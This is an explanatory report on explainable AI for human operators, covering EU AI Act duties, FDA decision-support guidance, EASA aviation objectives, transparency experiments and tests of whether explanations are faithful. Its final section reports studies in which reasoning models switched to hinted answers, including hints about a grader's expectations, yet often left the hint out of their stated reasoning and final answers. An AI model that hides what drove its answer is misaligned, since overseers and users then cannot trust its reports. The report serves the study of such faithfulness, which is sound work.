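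Explanations don't show how often a model fails. A wrong output can have a plausible explanation, so a reviewer who finds 3,000 explanations plausible can't conclude that all 3,000 predictions were correct. *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) goes further and argues that explanations of individual predictions are unlikely to give well-founded reassurance, and that hospitals should rely on thorough validation. It objects mainly to explanations at the bedside and accepts that developers can use the same methods to find faults.

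A maker that claims operators will use the explanations to catch the system's mistakes needs trials with people to support that claim, because explanations can have the opposite effect. In the apartment-price experiments, a visible formula made participants worse at correcting a bad price.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires the makers of "high-risk" systems, whom it calls providers, to produce some of this evidence and pass it on. One class of high-risk system covers the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. The other covers AI systems that are products, or safety components of products, regulated by the laws listed in Annex I, such as the one on medical devices, if the product needs an outside assessment.

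Article 13, which RGPD reproduces online, requires the maker to make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The maker must also supply instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear" and that state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and the known circumstances in which it may create risks. Where applicable, the instructions must also describe the system's technical ability to explain its output and give deployers the information they need to interpret it, which the appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* identifies as the points on explainability. The article does not expressly require a reason with every output. A maker could try to comply through good instructions and training, much as the nurses on the second ward learned to use the risk score without a list of weights.

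*Article 14*, as published online by the European Commission, requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output, override that output and stop the system. Makers must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, which the article explicitly names.

Awareness may not achieve much. Many pilots in the flight simulator study overlooked traffic even though the researchers had told them what the aid considered. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) criticise the Act for concentrating on makers, since the design of the task and the workplace also causes the bias. They question whether the law should require awareness or regulate the risk itself, and point out that a duty about what operators keep in mind would be hard to enforce.

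Deployers, such as hospitals and banks, have their own duties under Article 26. They must follow the maker's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and monitor the system in use. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must tell the maker and suspend use. *Obligations on deployers*, a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing, adds that employers must inform workers before introducing a high-risk system in the workplace, and that deployers must tell people when such a system is used in decisions about them.

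Someone who suffers a significant adverse decision based on the output of a system in Annex III has the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision (RGPD, *Article 86*). The right does not cover critical infrastructure or systems that are high-risk only under Annex I, which include much medical software.

A ruling under the EU's older data-protection law suggests what "meaningful" might require. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit score. The Court of Justice held that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step in the computation would be an adequate explanation. A list of 40 weights would probably be inadequate too. The court suggested that the company could tell the customer how the result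 would have changed if their personal data had been different.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not change the wording of the four articles.

| Article | Who has the duty | Systems in Annex III | Systems under Annex I |
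|---|---|---|---|
| 13, information for deployers | Maker | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| 14, human oversight | Maker | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| 26, use and monitoring | Deployer | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| 86, explanation to affected people | Deployer | 2 August 2026 | Does not apply |

It is not certain when the right in Article 86 starts to apply. The Omnibus postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III, and the European Commission's *Article 86* places the right in Chapter IX. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that provisions without a date of their own still apply from 2 August 2026. But the right depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. Under the amended Article 111, the Act covers high-risk systems that were on the market before the Chapter III date only if their design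 changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, these provisions would leave an affected person with little to invoke before December 2027, but the courts have not yet settled the point.

Article 111 will matter to operators for much longer. According to the recitals, a maker that has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the deadline may keep selling units of the same design without meeting the new requirements. A clinic could therefore install a diagnostic system in 2030 that comes without the information Article 13 requires. However, makers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

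The Omnibus also weakened the duty in Article 4, which already applied. Makers and deployers used to have to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. They must now take measures to support the development of this knowledge, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The Commission may limit parts of Articles 13 and 14 for medical devices and some other products if the laws specific to those products protect people equally well. Aircraft fall almost entirely outside these articles because aviation has its own legislation. Separate European aviation guidance covers what operators should be told.

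### The FDA's guidance on decision support

In the United States, a clinician's ability to check a recommendation helps determine whether a regulator examines the software at all. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software, but a 2016 law excludes decision-support software that meets four criteria. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the FDA's final guidance on these criteria. *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript by the consultancy Innolitics, reproduces the version that the FDA reissued on 29 January 2026 with a minor correction. The guidance describes how the agency interprets the law and is not binding.

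Software must meet four criteria to avoid regulation as a device. It must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work from ordinary medical information, such as a diagnosis or a single laboratory result, and it must support a health professional's decision without directing it. The maker must also intend the professional to be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

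For this last criterion, the FDA recommends that the maker describe in plain language how it developed and validated the algorithm, what data it used and how well the software performed in clinical studies. The software should also show the relevant facts about the patient and point out any missing or unexpected data. The FDA also recommends putting the most useful information first, to avoid overloading the reader. A list of influential factors would not be enough to meet these recommendations, because they call for evidence about the system as well as an explanation of the particular output.

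One of the FDA's examples is a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its maker discloses that it trained the algorithm on 100,000 cases from ten sites, and the clinician has plenty of time. The FDA would still treat the program as a device because the maker does not adequately disclose which information the program uses from the patient's record, whether the development and validation data were separate, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

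Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion however well it explains its output, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA links this to automation bias, which it expects to increase under time pressure. Two law firms have analysed the January revision, Cooley in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Covington in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Covington notes that the FDA moved the limit on time-critical software from the third criterion to the fourth without saying when a decision becomes time-critical. The FDA's examples offer a rough guide, since a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease can be exempt from regulation but one that predicts a cardiovascular event within 24 hours cannot.

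The FDA's list of device functions includes sepsis alarms and software that uses hourly measurements of pulse and blood oxygen to warn of deterioration. In 2024 the agency authorised the Sepsis ImmunoScore, a sepsis tool made by Prenosis, after reviewing evidence on its performance. Software that meets all four criteria gets no such review, so the clinician's own check has to take its place.

This gives makers a good reason to explain their software, but it relies heavily on the clinician. A doctor can compare a recommendation with a clinical guideline in a few minutes, but judging whether a validation study was sound takes skills and time that many doctors don't have. The criterion also depends on what the maker intends the doctor to be able to do. The FDA says only that developers may in some cases need usability testing to see whether they have met it, and does not ask them to test whether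 doctors catch wrong recommendations.

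## What operators need to be told, and when

The AI Act and the FDA's guidance leave makers much freedom over what an operator sees when making a decision. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which approves aircraft and their equipment, is more specific. Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, covers what an explanation should contain, how detailed it should be and when a crew should get it. The paper is not binding, but it indicates what EASA is likely to expect when companies apply for approval.

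EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an AI application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. It separates two kinds by audience. "Development and post-ops" explainability serves engineers, regulators and accident investigators. "Operational" explainability gives "end users" understandable information on how the system came to its results. These end users include pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers. (In aviation, the word "operator" usually means an airline.)

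The system should record enough data for investigators to reconstruct its inputs, its outputs and its interactions with the crew. If the system is on board, the memory must be able to survive a crash. If a crew diverted to Hanover and found it full, the record would show how the aid ranked the airports and what data it used, but not whether the crew understood the ranking. EASA suggests that companies may also need to record voices or images of the workstation to identify when cooperation between the crew and the system broke down.

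### How the need changes with the level of AI

EASA sorts AI systems by how much authority they have. The following table condenses its view of what the operator needs at each level.

| Level | What the system does | EASA's example | What the operator needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Adds to what the operator perceives | Display that helps pilots detect other aircraft | Nothing beyond existing rules on cockpit design |
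| 1B | Supports the operator's decision | Assistant that proposes a diversion airport | Enough to use the output in deciding |
| 2A | Does agreed tasks towards the operator's goal | Automatic configuration for the approach | Feedback on what the system decides and does |
| 2B | Works with the operator on a shared goal | Virtual co-pilot | Enough to negotiate with the system |
| 3A | Acts alone, but the operator can override it | One person managing several drones | Enough to override it when necessary |
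| 3B | Acts alone | Fully autonomous flight | Nothing, because there is no operator |

The step from Level 1A to 1B matters most for a diversion aid because EASA begins to require explanations designed for the purpose at 1B. But that step doesn't reliably mark where operators need help. The version of the simulator aid with coloured cells but no recommendations would probably count as Level 1A, yet the red cells were among the features that misled pilots.

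Issue 02 also leaves a gap in coverage because it applies only to machine learning. The hand-tuned aid in the simulator would come under the ordinary rules on cockpit design instead. But a pilot who is unsure if the fuel figure includes the final reserve has the same problem whether people or an algorithm chose the weights.

### What an explanation must achieve

EASA gives operational explainability five attributes: understandability, relevance, level of abstraction, timeliness and validity. Eight objectives, numbered EXP-10 to EXP-17, set out what a company applying for approval must do to address them.

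Under EXP-10, the company goes through every output that matters to the operator's task and works out what explanation each one needs. For the diversion aid, the outputs include the ranking, the figures for each airport and the colours. The operator needs reasons for the ranking but only a definition of the fuel figure.

EXP-11, on understandability, requires explanations to be clear and unambiguous, so that operators perceive them correctly, understand them in the context of their task and can act on them. A display reading "Fuel 2,400 kg" would not meet this requirement for the many pilots in the simulator who wanted to know what the figures covered. "Fuel on landing 2,400 kg, including 1,100 kg final reserve" would make this clear in one line.

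EXP-12, the objective that bears most directly on safety, concerns relevance. An explanation is relevant if it lets the recipient assess whether the system's decision or action is appropriate. A list of reasons that made pilots feel comfortable with Hanover without giving them a way to judge that choice would not meet EXP-12. EASA suggests six kinds of content, which a diversion aid could supply as follows.

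| Content | Possible form in a diversion aid |
|---|---|
| The goal | "Shortest time to a hospital", after a passenger's heart attack |
| The assumptions and context of training | "Trained on flights in Europe, mostly in daylight" |
| The usual way of reasoning | The weight of each criterion |
| The circumstances considered | Weather, runways and fuel, but no traffic |
| The strategic trade-offs | How much extra flying time the airline accepts to reach an airport with its own staff |
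| The sources of data | The weather report used, and its time of issue |

EASA illustrates the last item with two pilots who get their weather information from different sources. The sources may differ in their values and reliability, so both pilots need to know that they are using the same one.

None of the six items expressly requires the company to name what the system leaves out. A crew could infer from a list of the circumstances considered that traffic is missing, but they would have to notice this while dealing with an emergency. A briefing on what the AI considered had not been enough for many of the simulator pilots. A line beside the ranking, such as "Traffic not included: ask the controller", would at least show the omission where the crew is looking. Zhang and colleagues did not test such a line.

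Under EXP-13, the company should set the level of abstraction, by which EASA means the amount of detail, according to the task, the situation, and the operator's expertise and general trust in the system. Novices may need more detail than experts, and urgent situations call for short explanations. Under EXP-14, operators should be able to choose the level themselves if the system can be customised.

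An operator's trust in the system is a questionable reason to vary the detail of its explanations. EASA observes that an operator who trusts the system may accept a shorter explanation, while one with little trust may ask for more before accepting a decision. Operators do behave this way, but a designer who adjusted the detail to match would give the shortest explanations to the pilots most likely to accept a bad recommendation. Letting pilots choose the level of detail has a similar drawback, since a pilot can turn it down during months of routine flights and then lack the detail when it matters. EASA is not simply trying to raise trust, however, and points out that an explanation that warns of a malfunction will not make anyone trust the system more.

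EXP-17 requires the company to ensure that each explanation is valid, which is what faithfulness means here. EASA suggests ways of meeting EXP-11 to EXP-16 but lists none under EXP-17. Yet a clear, relevant and well-timed explanation that misdescribes the system could do more harm than a muddled one, because crews would be more likely to act on it.

### Before, during or after

EXP-15 requires the company to decide when the operator will get an explanation, given the urgency, the operator's needs and the effect on the operation. EXP-16 requires the system to supply an explanation, or more detail, when the operator asks for it.

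Operators can receive some explanations before the flight. EASA calls the knowledge they gain in training "latent explainability", because they can use it later to work out for themselves why the system did something. The nurses who learned to predict a risk score from recorded cases had this kind of knowledge. EASA adds that crews could learn beforehand how their airline has adapted the system. Latent knowledge takes up no time in an emergency, provided that the crew remembers it and the system has not changed since they learned it.

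Once the system is in use, EASA distinguishes explanations given before, during and after a decision or action. In its example of the first, the crew should know before a system lowers the landing gear, because this changes how the aircraft performs and the noise and drag could startle them. In general, the sooner an action will affect the flight, the stronger the case for explaining it beforehand. Information with long-term consequences can come while the system carries out its decision.

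Explanations can wait if the situation is time-critical, if the operator asks for more detail later or if the company has another good reason. They can also update the crew's understanding of the situation. EASA states that an operator would neither need nor benefit from a real-time explanation in a time-critical situation. This makes sense for a system that has to act within seconds, but it is less convincing for one that only advises, because a crew without reasons must either trust the advice or ignore it. The FDA, by contrast, treats urgency as a reason for outside review of advisory software.

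A diversion aid does not act, so the time that matters is before the crew commits to an airport. One way to apply EASA's objectives would be to spread the explanation over the whole flight:

- In training, pilots practise a case in which the aid puts a crowded airport first, and learn that its formula ignores traffic.
- Before departure, they see any changes in the airline's settings.
- In cruise, the tablet keeps a short list of airports within reach, so that the crew can see the ranking change as the flight proceeds.
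- When an emergency starts, it shows the first choice, the one or two criteria that decided it and the warning about traffic.
- On request, it opens the subscores and the source and age of each item of data.
- After the crew has chosen, it reports only changes that could alter the choice, such as fog at the new destination.

How much the aid shows at the start of an emergency would depend on how much time the crew has. They may have time for only a single line if there is smoke in the cabin, but can compare several airports in detail if their destination has closed and they have an hour of spare fuel. The simulator study weakly supports the early list, since pilots who had seen the aid's hints in normal flight decided faster on average when a passenger fell ill.

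### From guidance to rules

EASA has begun to turn this guidance into regulation. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA says the proposal responds to the part of the AI Act that includes Articles 13 and 14. Article 108 provides for aviation rules to take those articles into account. EASA's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base this work on Issue 02, so the objectives on explanation in Issue 02 are a likely starting point for the rules. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) reported that the notice is only the first part of a two-stage proposal.

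The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, considers "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. EASA's split by audience partly addresses this concern, because it lets engineers and investigators examine a model that a crew could not follow in flight, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks the crew must be able to follow it too.

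In June 2026 the agency released a proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper and invited comments until 12 August. EASA (2026) lists the main additions as reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), symbolic AI (reasoning from explicitly stated knowledge) and Level 3 systems. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters, reports that a new Level 0 covers systems that analyse information in the background without contact with an operator, and that the scope now includes large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Conventional programs in which people wrote every rule by hand remain outside the scope, so the hand-tuned diversion aid would still not qualify.

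Issue 03 keeps the distinction between operational and development explainability, but its treatment of Level 3 changes who the explanation is for. Under "remote oversight", as mefby describes it, a person steps in only when the system raises an alert. That person has not been following the flight, so the alert would have to include a description of the situation as well as the reason for the alert. Under "delegated oversight", an independent system monitors the flight instead of a person. Explanations for an operator then play no part in preventing an accident, and safety depends on the two systems and the evidence for them.

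In a paper prepared for a September conference of aviation regulators in Kuala Lumpur, EASA (2026) still lists both the amendment and Issue 03 as proposals. It recommends that the level of explanation fit the safety and operational context, and that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal as well as normal operations. It also suggests that an AI tool used by an approved aviation organisation may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but does need it if people rely on that output unchecked in a safety-related activity. This verification condition is stricter than the FDA's, which requires only that the maker intend clinicians to be able to check the output.

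### Adding information without adding workload

EASA expects that a long explanation may improve the operator's understanding, but processing it can slow everything down in a critical situation. A very short explanation can confuse the operator, which also causes delay. EASA therefore wants designers to find a compromise. Researchers who study people working with robots and drones have measured how much of a burden the added detail is.

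Many of them use the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. An "agent" here is a system that pursues a goal on someone's behalf. The model builds on Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which people perceive what is around them, understand what it means and anticipate what will happen next. Chen and colleagues sort the information that an agent can disclose into three matching levels:

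- Level 1 is the agent's current state, goals and plans. A diversion aid might show that Hamburg is closed and that it is looking for the nearest airport with a long enough runway.
- Level 2 is its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account. The aid might show that Hanover ranks first because it is close, and that Berlin lost points for a wet runway.
- Level 3 is the outcome it projects and how uncertain that is. The aid might show the fuel left on landing at Hanover, that it has no data on traffic there, and that Berlin stays within reach for another 12 minutes.

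These levels describe types of information, whereas EASA's levels describe how much authority a system has. EASA's six suggested contents cover most of the agent's goals and reasoning but not a projected outcome. EASA deals with confidence in the output under separate objectives. For the Hanover problem, the projection may be the most useful part, because a crew that knows how long Berlin will remain an option can ask the controller about traffic at Hanover without giving up that alternative.

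In 2016 Joseph Mercado, Chen and colleagues tested the levels in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. Thirty participants directed unmanned vehicles through a series of missions. For each mission, the agent proposed a preferred plan and a backup. Every participant worked with three versions of the display, which showed Level 1 alone, Levels 1 and 2, or all three. In three of the eight missions with each version, the preferred plan was wrong because the participant had received outside information that the agent lacked, such as the commander's intentions.

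Performance and trust both rose as the display showed more, but workload and response time did not. Mercado and colleagues contrast this with earlier research, in which greater transparency had improved performance but also increased workload and slowed responses. The result is encouraging for diversion aids because the agent's errors, like the Hanover error, came from a relevant fact missing from the calculation. But the participants had that fact in front of them, while a crew may first have to think of asking about traffic.

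In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (published online in 2022), Koen van de Merwe, Steven Mallam and Salman Nazir reviewed 17 controlled experiments. Overall, the results suggested that transparency improves situation awareness and performance without adding mental workload. The reviewers limit this conclusion to people who respond to an agent's proposals or supervise its work, and they report that results varied with the task and with how well designers had integrated the extra information into the main display. The conclusion therefore fits EASA's Levels 1B and 2 better than Level 3A, where a remote overseer must make sense of an unfamiliar situation at short notice.

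A flat workload score can also mean that people did not use the extra information. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Julia Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), participants guided a simulated convoy with help from an agent that suggested route changes. Participants who saw the agent's reasons accepted fewer bad suggestions than those who saw none, but the benefit shrank when the display also gave the age of the information behind each reason. The researchers suspect that the added detail was ambiguous, since participants had to decide how much an older report was worth. Both EASA's list and the German Aerospace Center's prototype include the source or age of data. A diversion aid could avoid some of the ambiguity by stating what the age implies, for example that a newer weather report is due in five minutes.

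### Charts or conversation

Letting operators question a system in ordinary language seems to meet EXP-16, which requires an explanation on request. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with a conventional display. The system in the study monitors a drone's network traffic and movements for cyberattacks, such as false signals or floods of data that block communication. The test model classified 81 per cent of cases correctly.

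The researchers divided 57 participants, all with some experience with AI, evenly into three groups. The control group saw only the system's verdict on each alert. The second group could also open a dashboard with four kinds of explanation. It showed how each measurement generally affects the probability of an attack, which measurements contributed most to this verdict, what would have to change for the verdict to change, and what happens when the user alters a value. The third group could get the same information by asking a chatbot, which ran the analysis and summarised the result in prose.

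All participants reviewed the same 20 alerts, of which the system had judged 14 correctly and six wrongly. The researchers chose cases in which the system's stated confidence did not indicate whether it was right. They recorded each participant's decision before and after using the interface, then gave a knowledge test and questionnaires. The chatbot's average ratings were slightly higher than the dashboard's for understanding (3.78 against 3.68), usefulness and related qualities (4.10 against 3.90) and trust (4.23 against 4.20). The results for participants' decisions were less favourable.

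| Average result | No explanation | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the system | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Switched to the system's verdict when they had been wrong and it was right | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Kept their own answer when they had been right and it was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Decided correctly | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Both interfaces improved accuracy, but the chatbot group did hardly better than if they had accepted every verdict without looking, which would have been right on 14 of 20 alerts, or 70 per cent. Both interfaces raised acceptance of correct verdicts from about 76 to 93 per cent. If participants could only accept or reject each verdict, the averages imply that the chatbot also raised acceptance of wrong verdicts, from about 70 to 80 per cent, while the dashboard left it at about 70 per cent overall.

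Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fluent prose made the system's verdicts easier to accept and its uncertainty less noticeable, whereas the dashboard kept people focused on the data. But the evidence for a difference between the two interfaces is weak. They tested only whether the three groups differed overall, and some of their test statistics look too large for 57 people whose scores overlapped so much. A rough comparison of the 29 and 11 per cent, based on the published averages and spreads, gives a p-value of about 0.15, so the gap could well be due to chance.

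The participants were also reviewing past alerts, and none had to defend a drone in flight. A crew choosing a diversion airport would have less time to question a chatbot and would need to know what to ask. A pilot who asks why Hanover ranks first could get a fluent, correct answer about distance and runways that leaves out traffic.

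## Whether an explanation is true of the system

Suppose a hospital's sepsis model raises an alert mainly because a doctor has just ordered antibiotics, but the screen lists fever, a fast pulse and low blood pressure as the reasons. The patient has all three, and they are real signs of sepsis, so a nurse would find the list convincing even though they did not produce the alert. The nurse would then think the software had independently confirmed the doctor's suspicion, when the alert depended mainly on the doctor's own order.

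An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the output, and plausible if it fits what the reader already believes. The nurse's list is plausible but unfaithful, while the negative weight on the number of rooms in the apartment-price formula is faithful but implausible. Operators can usually judge from the screen whether an explanation is plausible, but not whether it is faithful. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) gives the example of a doctor who relies on flawed advice because the explanation matches the doctor's own understanding of the case, even though the model doesn't work the way the explanation says.

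Most explanations of complex models are post hoc, meaning that a separate procedure generates them after training. According to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), this procedure usually either builds a simpler model that imitates the original or estimates how much each variable mattered. Both methods leave out detail to stay readable, and sometimes the missing detail determined the output. The paper adds that the imitations tend to be less accurate near the point where the output would change from one answer to another, and operators most need help with these borderline cases.

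### Dividing a score among its inputs

Feature attribution gives each input a number for its contribution to the output, often in a bar chart. SHAP, one of the best-known methods, uses a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the gains of a joint effort among the people who took part. The share of feature *i* is:

*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

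The sum runs over every set *S* of features that does not contain *i*, including the empty set. There are *n* features in total and |*S*| in the set, and *v*(*S*) is the output when the model has only the features in *S*. The last bracket is the amount that *i* adds to that output. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in *S* come before *i* if the features are added in random order. The Shapley value is therefore the amount that *i* adds, averaged over all possible orders.

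Suppose a risk score has two inputs, breathing rate (A) and pulse (B). The score is 10 with neither input, 30 with A alone, 20 with B alone and 60 with both.

| Order | What A adds | What B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 30 − 10 = 20 | 60 − 30 = 30 |
| B, then A | 60 − 20 = 40 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Average | 30 | 20 |

The two averages add up to 50, which is the rise from 10 to 60. If the patient's breathing returned to normal, the score would fall by 40, from 60 to 20, but a nurse who sees 30 points beside the breathing rate might expect it to fall by 30. The two inputs together add 20 points more than the sum of what each adds alone, and the formula splits the extra 20 points equally between them without showing that they exist.

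The result also depends on the baseline, which is the value used in place of an input that is left out. The chart may not show it. A model usually needs a value for every input, so "without the breathing rate" means "with some other breathing rate". The figures above could come from a baseline of a healthy adult who takes 16 breaths a minute. For a lung ward, the supplier might choose a baseline of 24 breaths a minute and leave the baseline pulse as it was. The score with neither input might then be 26 instead of 10, and the score with the pulse (B) alone 50 instead of 20. Depending on the order, the breathing rate (A) now adds 4 or 10 points and the pulse adds 24 or 30. On average, the breathing rate gets 7 points and the pulse 27.

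The order of importance has reversed, even though the patient, the model and the score of 60 are the same. Both charts are faithful, but they explain the score relative to different baselines, so a nurse who doesn't know the baseline can't tell what a chart means.

Neither chart shows whether the model should have used the breathing rate. If A were the order for antibiotics, its 30 points would accurately describe how much the model relied on it, but the order would be a poor basis for an early warning. Attribution methods can also highlight inputs that have no statistical link to the illness, which Afroogh and colleagues call suppressor variables. For example, if a skin thermometer reads too high in warm rooms, a good model might subtract part of the room temperature to correct for it. The chart would then give weight to the room temperature, and a nurse might wonder what it has to do with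 infection.

A model with 40 inputs has about a trillion possible sets of features, so unless the model allows a shortcut, the software has to estimate the values from a sample. Different samples can give different charts. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* lists this instability among the causes of bad explanations.

### Image regions, similar cases and counterfactuals

An explanation of an image model's output is usually a heat map that colours the regions with the most influence on that output. The map shows where the model responded but not what it responded to. If the colour covers the upper left lung on an X-ray, the model may have detected a collapsed lung or the tube that a doctor has already inserted to treat one. *Help Me Help the AI* (2022) reports a similar complaint from users of a bird-identification app, who wanted to know why a region mattered as well as which one did.

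Other systems show similar past cases as explanations. *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2023) used a model's internal numerical representation of a bird photo to find the three training photos with the closest representations. This shows which photos the model represents similarly, but the model did not compare the new photo with those three when it identified the bird. For one photo that the model correctly identified as a Nashville warbler, the search returned a painted bunting, a yellow-breasted chat and an American redstart.

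A counterfactual describes a change that would have led to a different output, such as "there would have been no alert if the pulse had been below 95". Engineers can check this claim by rerunning the model with the new value. But many such statements can be true of one alert, and designers have to choose one or two to display. The statements are also true only of the model, not of the patient's condition. A beta-blocker, for example, could stop the alert by lowering the pulse without making the patient any safer.

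Language models give their reasons in prose. Users may see a short justification beside the answer, or the longer working that some models write before they answer. This is the easiest kind of explanation to read, but the way a language model produces text does not guarantee that the reasons it writes are the ones that determined its answer.

### How researchers test faithfulness

One way to test an explanation is to delete the features it lists. In the sepsis example, an engineer would replace the patient's temperature, pulse and blood pressure with normal values. If the score hardly moved, but fell sharply once the engineer removed the antibiotic order, the list on the screen would be false. However, deletion can produce patient records unlike any in the training data, for which the model's output may mean little. If two inputs carry the same information, deleting one may not change the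 score even though the model uses both. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, point out that the results also depend on how the tester alters the features, so different versions of the test can give different results.

Another test is to replace a model's learned settings with random ones and draw the heat maps again, as *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) did with image models. This removes what the model learned, so a faithful heat map should change completely. Some methods passed, but the maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM changed little. They still looked sensible because they mostly traced the edges of objects, which are in the picture whatever the model has learned. The test can detect maps that don't depend on what the model learned, but a method that passes can still be wrong in other ways.

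Researchers can also plant a known cause in the training data. They might add a small mark to the X-rays of all the sick patients, so that the model can learn to rely on it, and then measure how much of the mark the heat map covers. They must first confirm that the model uses the mark, because it may have learned to recognise the disease instead. Baer and colleagues cite the criticism that high accuracy alone does not prove that a model in such a test relies on the intended feature.

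Developers report higher scores on these tests as evidence of better explanations. Baer and colleagues tested whether differences in these scores matter to the people who read the explanations. Their 200 participants saw jagged line graphs and predicted whether an AI would label each one A or B. The label depended on whether one short stretch of the graph contained a peak or a valley. This stretch was hard to find among the other peaks and valleys, and a heat map marked it. There was no real AI, so the researchers knew the true cause of every label and could shift the heat map away from the stretch by an exact amount. Participants practised on 20 graphs with feedback, then predicted the labels of 20 more without feedback.

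| Overlap of the heat map with the true cause | Average share of correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Guessing would get 50 per cent of the predictions right. With an overlap of 70 per cent or less, no participant got more than three-quarters right. The study did not establish whether accuracy really dropped when the overlap fell from 100 to 85 per cent. Even when the heat map was fully correct, many participants scored near chance, and only 14 of 51 described the right pattern afterwards.

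Participants' ratings of the explanations matched their performance only in the group with fully correct heat maps. A hospital therefore can't rely on staff feedback to reveal that an explanation is partly wrong. The exact percentages may not apply to other displays, because the task was artificial and the participants had only 20 practice graphs.

### Reasons written by language models

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before it answers. In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested whether the chain of thought mentions what influenced the answer. Its researchers asked a model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one of the options. If the answer changed to the hinted option, the hint had probably caused the change, so the chain of thought should mention the hint.

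*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gives the results as 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes the 25 per cent as a low reached with some types of hint. Young also reports that training that made the models exploit hints more often did not make them disclose it, and that they mentioned such hints less than 2 per cent of the time.

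Young then ran a similar test on 12 models that anyone can download. He used 498 questions and six types of hint, each pointing to a wrong answer, and found 10,276 cases in which a model switched to that answer. One method used another language model to judge whether the written reasoning relied on the hint. A second method mostly searched for telltale phrases and passed unclear cases to a panel of three models. The table gives the share of cases that each method counted as acknowledging the hint, excluding the sixth type, which only reordered the options.

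| Hint | Single judge | Phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the data attached to the question | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |
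| All cases | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The result for the professor's opinion depends heavily on the definition used. Almost every model that followed the professor mentioned the professor somewhere, but in nearly half of the cases the judge did not classify the reasoning as relying on that opinion. Nobody checked a sample by hand to see which method was more accurate. The single judge's rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent, and a model's size did not predict its rate well. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent here and 39 per cent in Anthropic's study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a looser definition, so the two figures don't show that DeepSeek-R1 improved.

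Operators often see only the final answer, and most final answers left out the hints. A rough keyword count found the hints in about 87.5 per cent of the written reasoning but in only 28.6 per cent of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. If a doctor writes "probably pneumonia" in a request to such a system and gets back "pneumonia" with a list of matching symptoms, the doctor may take this for a second opinion when the system could just be repeating the doctor's own guess.

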